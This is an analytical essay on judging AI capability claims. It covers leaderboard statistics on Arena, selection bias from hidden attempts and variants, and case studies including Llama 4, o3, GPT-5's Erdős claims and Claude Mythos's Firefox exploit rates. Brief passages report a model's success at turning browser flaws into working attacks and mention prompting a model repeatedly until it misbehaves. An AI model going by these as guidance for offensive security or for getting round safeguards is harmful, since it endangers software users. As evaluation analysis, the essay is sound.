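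Success on a task should count for a lot if the task really was difficult. The best evidence of difficulty is a record of able people trying and failing. An open problem is not necessarily hard, since few people may have worked on it.

How long a model worked unaided should count too, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps, as they do in pass^k. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time, so one success favors the more reliable model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. For a hundred-step task, the completion rates are 37% and 0.6%, and the ratio is 62. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Real agents often notice and fix their errors, so the true ratio is probably smaller, and help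 from a person lowers it further.

Novelty matters because a model may have seen a published solution in training. Many programmers have published clones of Minecraft, so a model that builds one may be adapting their code. If nobody had solved a problem before, the model can't have copied a complete answer, although it may still have combined known methods.

Checked correctness is what makes the other three features count, since weak models can easily write long, original and wrong answers to hard problems.

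Polish and spectacle usually say little about how capable a model is. A designer can make any model's output look better, and a viewer can admire a game's graphics in seconds without finding out whether it saves the player's progress. Long, neatly formatted answers can sway voters on arena leaderboards in a similar way. The 17 million lines of code in the Riemann proof shouldn't add to its weight either, because a shorter proof of the same theorem would have been at least as impressive. But a feature that is irrelevant to one claim can be evidence for another. If the question is whether a model can design attractive web pages, an evaluator should look at polish.

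Both of FiveThirtyEight's discounts should apply even to the informative features. Once a model has worked alone for a week, an eighth day adds less evidence than the second did. Since a newer model usually outdoes its predecessor, only the improvement beyond what people expected should count. A disappointing success can even lower an estimate, as a narrow win does in Szczecinski's system. If a leading model finishes a task only after an expert rescues it five times, and everyone expected it to finish alone, observers should lower their estimate of its ability.

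Kovalchik's result for sets won is a reason not to count related features separately. Hard problems usually take a long time, so difficulty and length partly measure the same thing. Someone who revises their view once for each will end up too confident.

### Why one-prompt demos wear out

After a big release, people quickly fill social media with the same few demonstrations, each made with a single prompt. Favourites include a copy of Minecraft, a ball bouncing inside a rotating box, and a pelican riding a bicycle, which the model has to draw by writing code in the SVG image format. The results are easy to share because anyone can judge them at a glance, for example by seeing whether the bicycle has pedals.

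The pelican was a reasonable test when it was new, because developers had no reason to prepare for it. Suppose a model with strong general skill at drawing through code produces a good pelican 60% of the time, and a weak one does so 5% of the time. A good pelican then has a likelihood ratio of 12, so it raises the probability that the model is strong from 20% to 75%.

Once the test is famous, a developer has a reason to train for it and time to do so before the next release. If the strong model now succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 50%, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the same pelican raises the belief only to 31%. In item response theory terms, training has made the question easier and reduced its discrimination. A bad pelican is now more informative than a good one. It lowers the belief from 20% to about 5%, compared with about 10% before the training.

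A better pelican could also come from a real improvement in drawing with code. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by asking for something equally hard that nobody has publicised, such as a heron pushing a wheelbarrow. A model with the general skill should draw both about equally well, while one trained specifically on pelicans should do worse on the heron.

Some benchmarks apply the same idea on a larger scale. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, and ARC-AGI keeps a set of its puzzles private. Private puzzles can't become popular demonstrations, though, because people need to see a task to be impressed by the answer.

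## How arena leaderboards weigh votes for a new model

On arena leaderboards, visitors write the prompts, so developers can't prepare for a short list of famous ones. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the best-known leaderboard, Arena, in May 2023. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. It now ranks models for text, images, video, web development and other uses. New models arrive nearly every week, so Arena's staff have to decide how far one vote should move a score, when a new model has enough votes to rank, and whether a big win should count for more than a narrow one.

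### From Elo to one fit over all the votes

Arena first used Elo's rule, updating scores after every vote. The staff looked for a K-factor that would keep scores stable but let strong new models rise quickly. The scores still varied a lot, so the staff ran Elo on 1,000 random shufflings of the same votes and combined the results. In December 2023, with about 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, they replaced Elo with a Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site then, announced the change in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

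The votes had to be shuffled because Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose a model starts level with its opponents, whose ratings stay fixed. With K at 20, five wins followed by five losses leave it about 6 points below them, while five losses followed by five wins leave it about 6 points above. A Bradley–Terry fit uses only the total of five wins in ten games, so it rates the model level with its opponents in both cases.

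The fit has no K, and a vote from last year counts as much as one from today. Arena says this suits AI models better than chess players because the site has the entire history of votes in one place and most models don't change after release. Arena acknowledges in a later post that the fit can't follow a model that does change, whereas an Elo score can.

Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Arena had been counting votes for two versions of GPT-4 together, and when the staff separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. With that gap, voters would be expected to prefer the March version 57% of the time. The June version may have been worse, but the staff pointed out that the site's users might have changed over the summer, and that the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July. They put the March version back on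 the site, and it still did well across 1,000 new votes.

### What a thousand votes can show

Without a K, the effect of one vote depends on how many votes a model already has. Glicko's formulas show how. A vote adds *q*²*p*(1 − *p*) of information about a model's strength, where *p* is its expected score and *q* is ln 10 / 400. In an even contest *p* is one half, so *n* votes add up to *nq*²/4. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that total:

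standard error = 2 / (*q*√*n*) ≈ 347 / √*n* points

The effect of one more vote follows from the same quantities. A win in an even contest beats the expected score by 0.5, which gives a slope of *q*/2. Dividing the slope by the total information gives the change in the score:

change = (*q*/2) / (*nq*²/4) = 2 / (*qn*) ≈ 347 / *n* points

| Votes | Standard error | 95% interval | Change from one more vote |
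|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 points | ±68 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points | ±21.5 | 0.35 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | ±6.8 | 0.03 points |

The fit therefore works like Elo with a K of about 695/*n*, where *n* is the number of votes on the model so far. K is about 20 after 35 votes and 0.7 after 1,000. Arena's staff no longer need to choose between ratings that are stable and ratings that adjust quickly, because each vote moves a new model's rating a lot and has less effect as votes accumulate.

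These figures assume that all contests are even, the opponents' scores are exactly right and the votes are independent. Real intervals are usually wider. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also builds scores from people's votes, gives its leading model an interval of ±9 from 13,645 samples. If its points mean the same thing, the formula gives ±5.8, so those samples are only as informative as about 5,700 independent votes in even contests.

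The top models' scores on a leaderboard often differ by less than the uncertainty in a new model's score. On 5 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the text ranking with 1487 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking was second with 1475, according to a forecasting question on Good Judgment Open (2026). A 12-point lead means voters prefer the leader to the runner-up about 51.7% of the time. Distinguishing that from a tie with 95% confidence would take about 6,400 votes for each model, even under the formula's favourable assumptions.

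### The rules for newcomers

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't include a prior belief about new models unless someone adds one, so a model that won all of its first ten votes would get an infinite score. FIDE avoids this problem by adding two imaginary draws, and Arena avoids it by waiting for more votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, requires a model to collect at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the leaderboard. By then a prior hardly matters, since two imaginary draws would lower the score of a model 200 points above its opponents by only half a point.

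To collect votes sooner, Arena shows visitors new models more often than older ones. This creates a problem because a new model then has an unusual mix of opponents. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of rating systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, it could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Glicko gave the most consistent rankings when the numbers were uneven.

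In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved form of reweighting, which gives each battle less weight the more often similar battles occur. For example, a new model might beat model A 70% of the time and model B 40% of the time, although A and B have equal scores. No single score for the new model fits both results. If three quarters of its votes come from battles with A, its overall win rate is 62.5% and its score is 89 points above theirs. If only a quarter of its votes come from those battles, its score is 17 points below theirs. With equal weight on both opponents, its score is 35 points above theirs regardless of how the votes are split.

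Reweighting makes a new model's score less precise. If the model has 750 votes against A and 250 against B, the reweighted score from those 1,000 votes is only as precise as one from 750 votes split evenly between A and B. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that the intervals became wider and that more models would be tied as a result. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* why more votes can't replace reweighting. When people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, two sites that pair models differently can produce different rankings however many votes they collect.

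Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end, so no one can hide a bad result. Developers can also test unreleased models under anonymous names and withdraw them, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises. Since September 2025, if a company releases a model after such a test, Arena has labelled its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Arena warns that scores may shift as people's prompts and votes change after the launch.

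### Two early scores that Arena revised

On 21 April 2026 Arena (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had entered the text-to-image ranking with 1512 points, 242 more than the second-placed model. It was the largest lead in the site's history, and nearly a million people viewed the announcement. With a lead of that size, voters should prefer the new model to the runner-up 80% of the time. Eight days later Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) attributed the lead to the model's ability to plan an image before drawing it.

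Arena updated the score on 5 May. It explained in its changelog that the new score reflects "performance across Arena's full user base" and that scores stabilise as public use grows. The entry doesn't include the old or new score.

Chance can't explain a 242-point lead. With 1,000 votes and an 80% win rate, the 95% interval is about ±27 points. But that interval covers only random variation in the votes from one group of people. If early users ask for different kinds of images from later ones, an early score can be precise and still differ from the later one. Someone who read the announcement in April could be almost certain that the model was the best on the site for early users, but less certain how large its lead would be for everyone else.

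The second case is Claude Fable 5, which joined several of Arena's rankings on 10 June 2026 and the search ranking five days later. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores for code, vision, documents and search using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. If votes had arrived at a steady rate since 10 June, the change would have discarded about two thirds of them and made the intervals about 70% wider.

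### Rank spread

Arena publishes two ranks for each model. The ordinary one is simply the model's place when all the models are sorted by score. The other, the rank spread, was added in November 2025 and gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. Arena defines its two ends as follows:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's interval

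worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The table applies this to an invented newcomer with about 1,000 votes and three established models with many more.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1500 | 1479–1521 | 1 | 1–3 |
| A | 1490 | 1485–1495 | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 1475 | 1470–1480 | 3 | 2–3 |
| C | 1460 | 1455–1465 | 4 | 4 |

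The newcomer could be third because the lower end of its interval, 1479, is below the upper ends for A and B, 1495 and 1480. It has the highest score, but only about an 82% chance of being better than A. The *Ranking* method of TTS Arena, a separate leaderboard for synthetic speech, instead sorts models by the lower end of the interval, which would put A first.

The spread is also a cautious measure. It includes the possibility that B is ahead of the newcomer, although the newcomer has about a 99% chance of being the better of the two. B would be ahead only if the newcomer's score were much too high and B's were slightly too low, and these errors seldom happen together.

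Some real spreads are much wider. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had possible ranks from 1 to 29, and the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. Someone who read only the first column would have thought that Arena had found the best model for mathematics.

### A score before any votes

Since 30 July 2026 Arena has also published scores for models that people have barely begun to vote on. It calls this system AutoEval. Arena trained a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number for how much people are likely to prefer it, on millions of past votes. To score a new model, AutoEval does the following:

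1. It takes real prompts from the site, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model rates both answers and turns the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new one.
4. Arena's usual ranking method combines these predicted votes with people's real votes on the other models.

The result is ready in under an hour. Arena labels it "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

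To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released after that. The predicted ranking correlated above 0.98 with the later ranking from real votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. The correlation is high partly because the models varied widely, and leading models are easy to tell from very weak ones. The comparisons of close models are a better guide to AutoEval's accuracy near the top of the ranking.

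An AutoEval score can serve as the prior that the Bradley–Terry fit lacks. Suppose its error has a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumed figure, not Arena's). The standard error from *n* votes in even contests is 347/√*n*, which equals 10 when *n* is about 1,200, so the prediction is as informative as about 1,200 such votes. If AutoEval predicts 1480 and the first 1,000 votes give 1500, the best combined estimate is 1489, with an interval of about ±14.5 instead of ±21.5. If Arena then drops the prediction, it loses that extra precision.

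The prediction is based on earlier models' answers and earlier voters' preferences, so it is least reliable for a model that does something new. Arena points out that people's preferences change over time and that the differences between leading models have become subtler.

Sargent and colleagues propose averaging an AI judge's predictions over a large set of prompts, then correcting that average by comparing predictions with votes on the prompts where people did vote. Their method gives the predictions more weight when the judge has been accurate and almost none when it has not. In simulations, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Unless the judge is perfect, though, the site must still collect some votes on randomly chosen pairs of models.

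### What a vote leaves out

A vote on Arena records which answer won but not by how much. A model that gives slightly better answers 60% of the time and disastrous ones 40% of the time scores 70 points above its opponents, the same as if its wins were huge and its losses tiny. NVIDIA's arena software, by contrast, lets voters say whether they prefer an answer or strongly prefer it. In sports, including margins of victory improved predictions only modestly, so Arena may lose little by ignoring them when it ranks models by average quality, but the missing information matters more to a user who needs to avoid disastrous answers.

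Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If people prefer a new model on half of the prompts, prefer its opponent on a quarter and call the rest ties, the new model scores 62.5%, which puts it 89 points ahead. If Arena ignored ties, it would be 120 points ahead. A tie can mean that both answers were excellent or that both were useless, and Arena scores the two cases the same way.

Votes also reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for this in August 2024, called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

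log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style effect × style difference

The first version measured each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

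Style control estimates the effects of style and the models' strengths together. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes, and so appears to be 70 points above its opponents, but its answers are always twice as long as theirs. If, across all the votes, doubling an answer's length adds 40 points to any model's rating, style control leaves this model only 30 points ahead. In the real data, length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

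Style control can correct too much. A long answer may win because it includes a useful explanation, and the fit then attributes some of the model's real quality to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly. Style control can also correct too little, because voters respond to features it doesn't adjust for. In a later post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and emotional tone.

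Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. People in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias.

AI judges can have a far stronger bias towards one position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge, shown the same pairs in both orders, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its decisions. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results stops the bias from favouring either model, but the bias still makes the judge look less able to tell good answers from bad. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its measured sensitivity to small differences in quality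 falls to about 36% of the true value. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, a ranking from AI judges put Claude v1 first, but after a correction for position it put GPT-4 first, as people's votes did.

No correction can turn voters' preferences into a measure of ability. In October 2026 Arena reported training an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, on five million of the site's votes and on scores for specific qualities. The model rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. A new model's high score can therefore come partly from training on voters' preferences, which may not match a particular user's needs.

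### Deleting a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then deleted them and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another, GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

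The two votes were 0.003% of the 57,477 in the data set, but the leaderboard is less fragile than that percentage makes it sound. The average model had about 1,800 votes, and GPT-4-1106-preview had the most. Deleting two surprising defeats from a model with 1,800 votes raises its score by about a point at most. The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore almost tied, and nobody should have relied on their order.

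The deleted votes were also the ones whose removal would most disrupt the existing ranking, whereas random noise can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a model has 500 wins and 500 losses against evenly matched opponents. The table compares deleting votes at random with deleting only losses.

| Votes deleted | Typical change if random | Change if all are losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |
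| 100 | 3.7 points | 39 points |

The effects of random deletions mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes deleted. Chosen deletions all push the result in the same direction, so their effect grows at least in proportion to that number. A confidence interval measures the effect of random deletions, while Huang and colleagues' test measures the effect of chosen ones and can show that a conclusion depends on a few unusual votes that someone ought to check.

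Analysts shouldn't automatically delete votes that look odd. A model with a 95% chance of winning each contest should still lose one in twenty, and removing those losses would make its score too high.

Large leads are much harder to reverse. GPT-Image-2's first lead implied that it would win 80% of votes against the runner-up. At that rate, about 600 of its wins in 1,000 votes would have to be removed to bring the two models level. A few strange votes were unlikely to account for a lead that large, so the uncertainty about it came from who was voting.

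In the same test, changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's vision leaderboard and 17 of 109,892 games in professional basketball, but 92 of 3,355 human votes on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because experts judged the answers to carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also compared only six models, and a small group is less likely to have two nearly equal leaders.

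Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared random changes to the Chatbot Arena votes with carefully chosen ones. Up to 30 random changes hardly moved the overall order, and reversing 30 chosen results swapped only about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models. Across their data sets, making two neighbouring models change places and end up with intervals that didn't overlap took on average 13 times as many changes as just reversing the order of their scores.

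Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every vote involving the most influential model, which made up 6.2% of the data. Of the remaining 63 models, 28 changed rank, and one moved ten places. Arena often retires old models but keeps their past votes in the calculation, which limits this kind of disruption. But a new model never faces the retired ones, so its score depends entirely on battles with the models still on the site.

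## Demonstrations chosen from many attempts

Developers can test many versions of a model on Arena and release only the one that scored best. Companies and users often pick demonstrations in a similar way, by trying a task several times and publishing what worked. An observer who sees only the published result learns that at least one attempt succeeded. This is often much weaker evidence of ability than a success on a single attempt, because a poor model can also succeed if it gets enough tries.

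### Twenty hidden attempts

In the earlier example, the evaluator's probability that a new model was capable rose from 20% to 50% after one success. The likelihood ratio was 4, because a capable model succeeds half the time and an incapable one succeeds only one time in eight.

Now suppose the developer ran the task 20 times and published one success without mentioning the other attempts. A capable model would almost certainly succeed at least once, since it fails all 20 attempts only about once in a million. An incapable model fails all 20 with probability (7/8)^20, or 6.9%, so it succeeds at least once 93.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.931, or about 1.07, and the probability that the model is capable rises only from 20% to 21%.

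If a capable model succeeds with probability *p*, an incapable one with probability *q*, and the developer makes *N* attempts, the general formula is:

likelihood ratio = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*)

| Attempts behind one published success | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.36 | 25% |
| 20 | 1.07 | 21% |
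| 50 | 1.001 | 20% |

If the developer published all 20 results, the evaluator would learn far more. Each success multiplies the odds by 4 and each failure multiplies them by 4/7, so six or more successes would strengthen the belief that the model succeeds half the time, and five or fewer would weaken it. If only one attempt had succeeded, the evaluator could be almost certain that the model didn't succeed half the time. If the developer hid the 19 failures, the same success would be very weak evidence for the model.

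Hidden attempts matter much less when luck can hardly ever produce a success, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If an incapable model had a one in a million chance on each attempt and a capable model had a one in two chance, 20 hidden attempts would lower the likelihood ratio from 500,000 to about 50,000, which is still very strong evidence.

The attempts can also come from people other than the developer. Suppose ten people each ask a new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and someone posts a good result if there is one. If a strong model succeeds 60% of the time and a weak one 5%, as in the earlier example of an unpublicised test, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 for a single attempt to 2.5 for ten. The same arithmetic applies when researchers try many prompts until one makes a model misbehave.

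### The best of several equal scores

Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is the true value plus some luck, and the highest score usually belongs to the version with the best luck.

A single score has about a 96.6% chance of being less than 1.82 standard errors too high. Twenty independent scores all stay below that level with probability 0.966^20, or about 50%, so the best of 20 is more than 1.82 standard errors too high about half the time. Its average error is slightly larger, at 1.87 standard errors. The table converts these averages into points on Arena's scale, using the standard error of 347/√*n* for *n* votes in even contests.

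| Equal versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The error grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 10 versions to 50 increases it by less than 50%, while tripling the votes on each version cuts it by about 40%.

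### Meta's 27 variants

The main public dispute about this effect concerns Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from researchers at Cohere, a company that enters its own models on the site, and at several universities and other research institutes. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to collect 5,864 battles, prompting the anonymous models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models, had another 16 variants on the leaderboard for images.

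Meta then publicised a model that ranked second on the leaderboard, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Outsiders never saw the other variants' scores, so they couldn't tell how much of that ranking was due to luck.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the possible gain by simulation, but its figures are inconsistent. According to Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the original simulation showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. In the paper's current version, the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives about 100 points for 10. The table shows how much the variants' scores would have to vary to produce each gain, if the scores follow a bell curve.

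| Where the figure appears | Variants | Gain | Standard deviation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation, as Arena describes it | 20 | 100 points | 54 points |
| Summary box, current version | 10 | 100 points | 65 points |
| Main text and appendix, current version | 20 | 50 points | 27 points |

With 3,000 votes, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 6 points. Nearly all the simulated gain therefore comes from the assumption that the variants really differ in quality.

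The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live Arena site without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. Two identical models with errors of that size should differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about 27% of the time. The gap was therefore unremarkable given the amount of noise Arena's own intervals indicate. A developer who always released the better-scoring of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average.

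A second pair, two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059. Equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so these two probably differed in quality. But the researchers describe the scores as "the extreme ends" of what the two models obtained, so they may have selected this gap too.

### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the 100-point figure came from numbers the researchers had chosen and not from anything on the site. Its technical note explains that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve with a mean of 1200, without using the Bradley–Terry model. A larger assumed spread would automatically have produced a larger gain. (The current version of the simulation does generate battles and fit a Bradley–Terry model, but the result still depends on the assumed spread.)

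Arena ran its own simulation with variants of equal ability, using real votes to set the starting conditions, and found that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points. Arena also argued that this gain shrinks over time as new users vote, because a variant's luck in testing does not carry over to later votes.

Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model. Developers normally finish training with several candidates, and Arena thinks a benchmark is partly meant to help them find the best one. Arena also complained that the researchers had left out the overlapping confidence intervals for the identical Aya copies. The current version of the paper includes them.

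Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. By Arena's count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It said large labs submit more models because they develop more.

### How much of the gain is luck

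Arena is right that luck can't produce a gain close to 100 points under its usual conditions. For 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, picking the highest score gives an average gain of about 14 points, slightly more than Arena's figure of 11. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 in its appendix because it multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln *N*), an approximation that is too high for 50 models.

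But a gain of 11 to 14 points matters at the top of the ranking, where the leader was only 12 points ahead in February 2026.

New votes reduce the bias, but more slowly than Arena's phrase "quickly goes to zero" might suggest. If a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes halve the average error to 7 points. Reducing it to 1.4 points takes 27,000 new votes in total. Arena could remove the bias immediately by discarding the votes from before the release. But journalists and customers may already have seen the early score by then, which is a good reason for Arena to label it "preliminary".

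Arena's point about better models is also correct. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The best measured score will be about 47 points above the average variant's true score. About 43 of those points come from real differences between the variants, and about 4 come from luck.

"Better" here means that Arena's visitors prefer the answers, though, and Llama 4 is an example of how narrow that measure can be. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement reprinted by the software developer Simon Willison. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It ranked second, but fell to fifth when Arena corrected for style. The standard version,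 which Meta had released to the public, later ranked 32nd.

Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. More votes would not have corrected this, because people were voting on a model that the public wasn't getting.

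Access to Arena's data can produce similarly narrow gains. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

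The strongest remaining complaint is that developers' tests of unreleased variants are secret. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes Arena's first response, that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison replied that a developer could still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored best. He wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants the developer had tested and their scores.

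Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and see the results privately, and it doesn't commit Arena to publishing the number of variants. However, Arena has tightened its rules on substitution. A developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if it doesn't.

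A reader who knew the number of variants could roughly correct for luck. For 20 variants with 3,000 votes each, luck adds at most about 12 points on average, and less if the variants really differ. Without the number, the reader can't tell whether to subtract 12 points or nothing.

### OpenAI's o3 presentation

When a company publicises a demonstration, it also chooses which tasks to show and how much computing power to use. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, then its newest reasoning model, in a 25-minute live broadcast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the organisation's visual puzzles within the normal spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI also announced a score above 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored around 2%.

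In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus found o3's results impressive but called the event "a carefully curated demo". OpenAI had shown mathematics, programming and puzzles, but nothing that tested the model on open-ended problems. The public couldn't try o3, and the only outsiders who had tested it were François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, and his partner. Marcus also cited an estimate that the most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as paying people to solve the same puzzles. Chollet wrote that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and that passing his test didn't amount to achieving human-level general intelligence.

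ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed the o3 model released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested in December. Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, ran a new test, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The released model solved about 10% of the problems, according to BusinessGhana. OpenAI had said during the broadcast that the 25% score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and its published results had also included a lower score.

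On the chess scale, going from 2% to 25% is a gain of about 485 points, and going from 2% to 10% is a gain of about 295. If the two tests were comparable, the released model kept roughly three fifths of the advertised gain, so the demonstration exaggerated an improvement that was real and large.

OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the test's problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it hadn't explained this clearly enough. A reader in December 2024 would have needed to know about this access to judge the score, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

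Marcus was right that the broadcast provided little evidence about reliability on other tasks. Ignoring it would still have been a mistake, because by late 2026 reasoning models had far surpassed anything in the broadcast.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. The claim relied on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks hundreds of Erdős's problems. Bloom replied that he lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

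The searches were good evidence that GPT-5 could find obscure mathematical papers, but almost no evidence that it could solve open problems, because a model that couldn't do original mathematics could have found the same papers. A problem labeled "open" on a website may already have been solved.

After the correction, people should have returned to roughly the estimate of GPT-5's mathematical ability they held before the announcement. Dropping far below it would also have been a mistake, because a false report of an ability is very weak evidence about how soon models will acquire it. Seven months later, an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's better-known conjectures, and AI proofs of far more famous problems followed within the year.

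### Claude Mythos and Firefox

The selection can also happen after a company publishes its results. In spring 2026 Anthropic described the security abilities of Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released to the public. In one test, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Enthusiasts repeated these two numbers as evidence of an enormous jump in the ability to attack real software.

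The test used an imitation of Firefox 147 without some of the browser's critical defences. Nearly all of Mythos's successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs from the test, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Critics also wondered whether the model had learned about the bugs in training.

The 72% was a real success rate for the full test, but the successes weren't independent. A hundred attacks that use the same two bugs show that the model can reliably exploit those bugs, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do with a new one. The 4.4% rate is a better guide to that. It still looks like progress, because Opus 4.6 reached only 1% with both bugs available.

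Critics of the claims also said that outside researchers had found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller open models. The strength of this argument depends on how much help the smaller models had. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding it in a whole program, so a fair comparison would give every model the same starting point.

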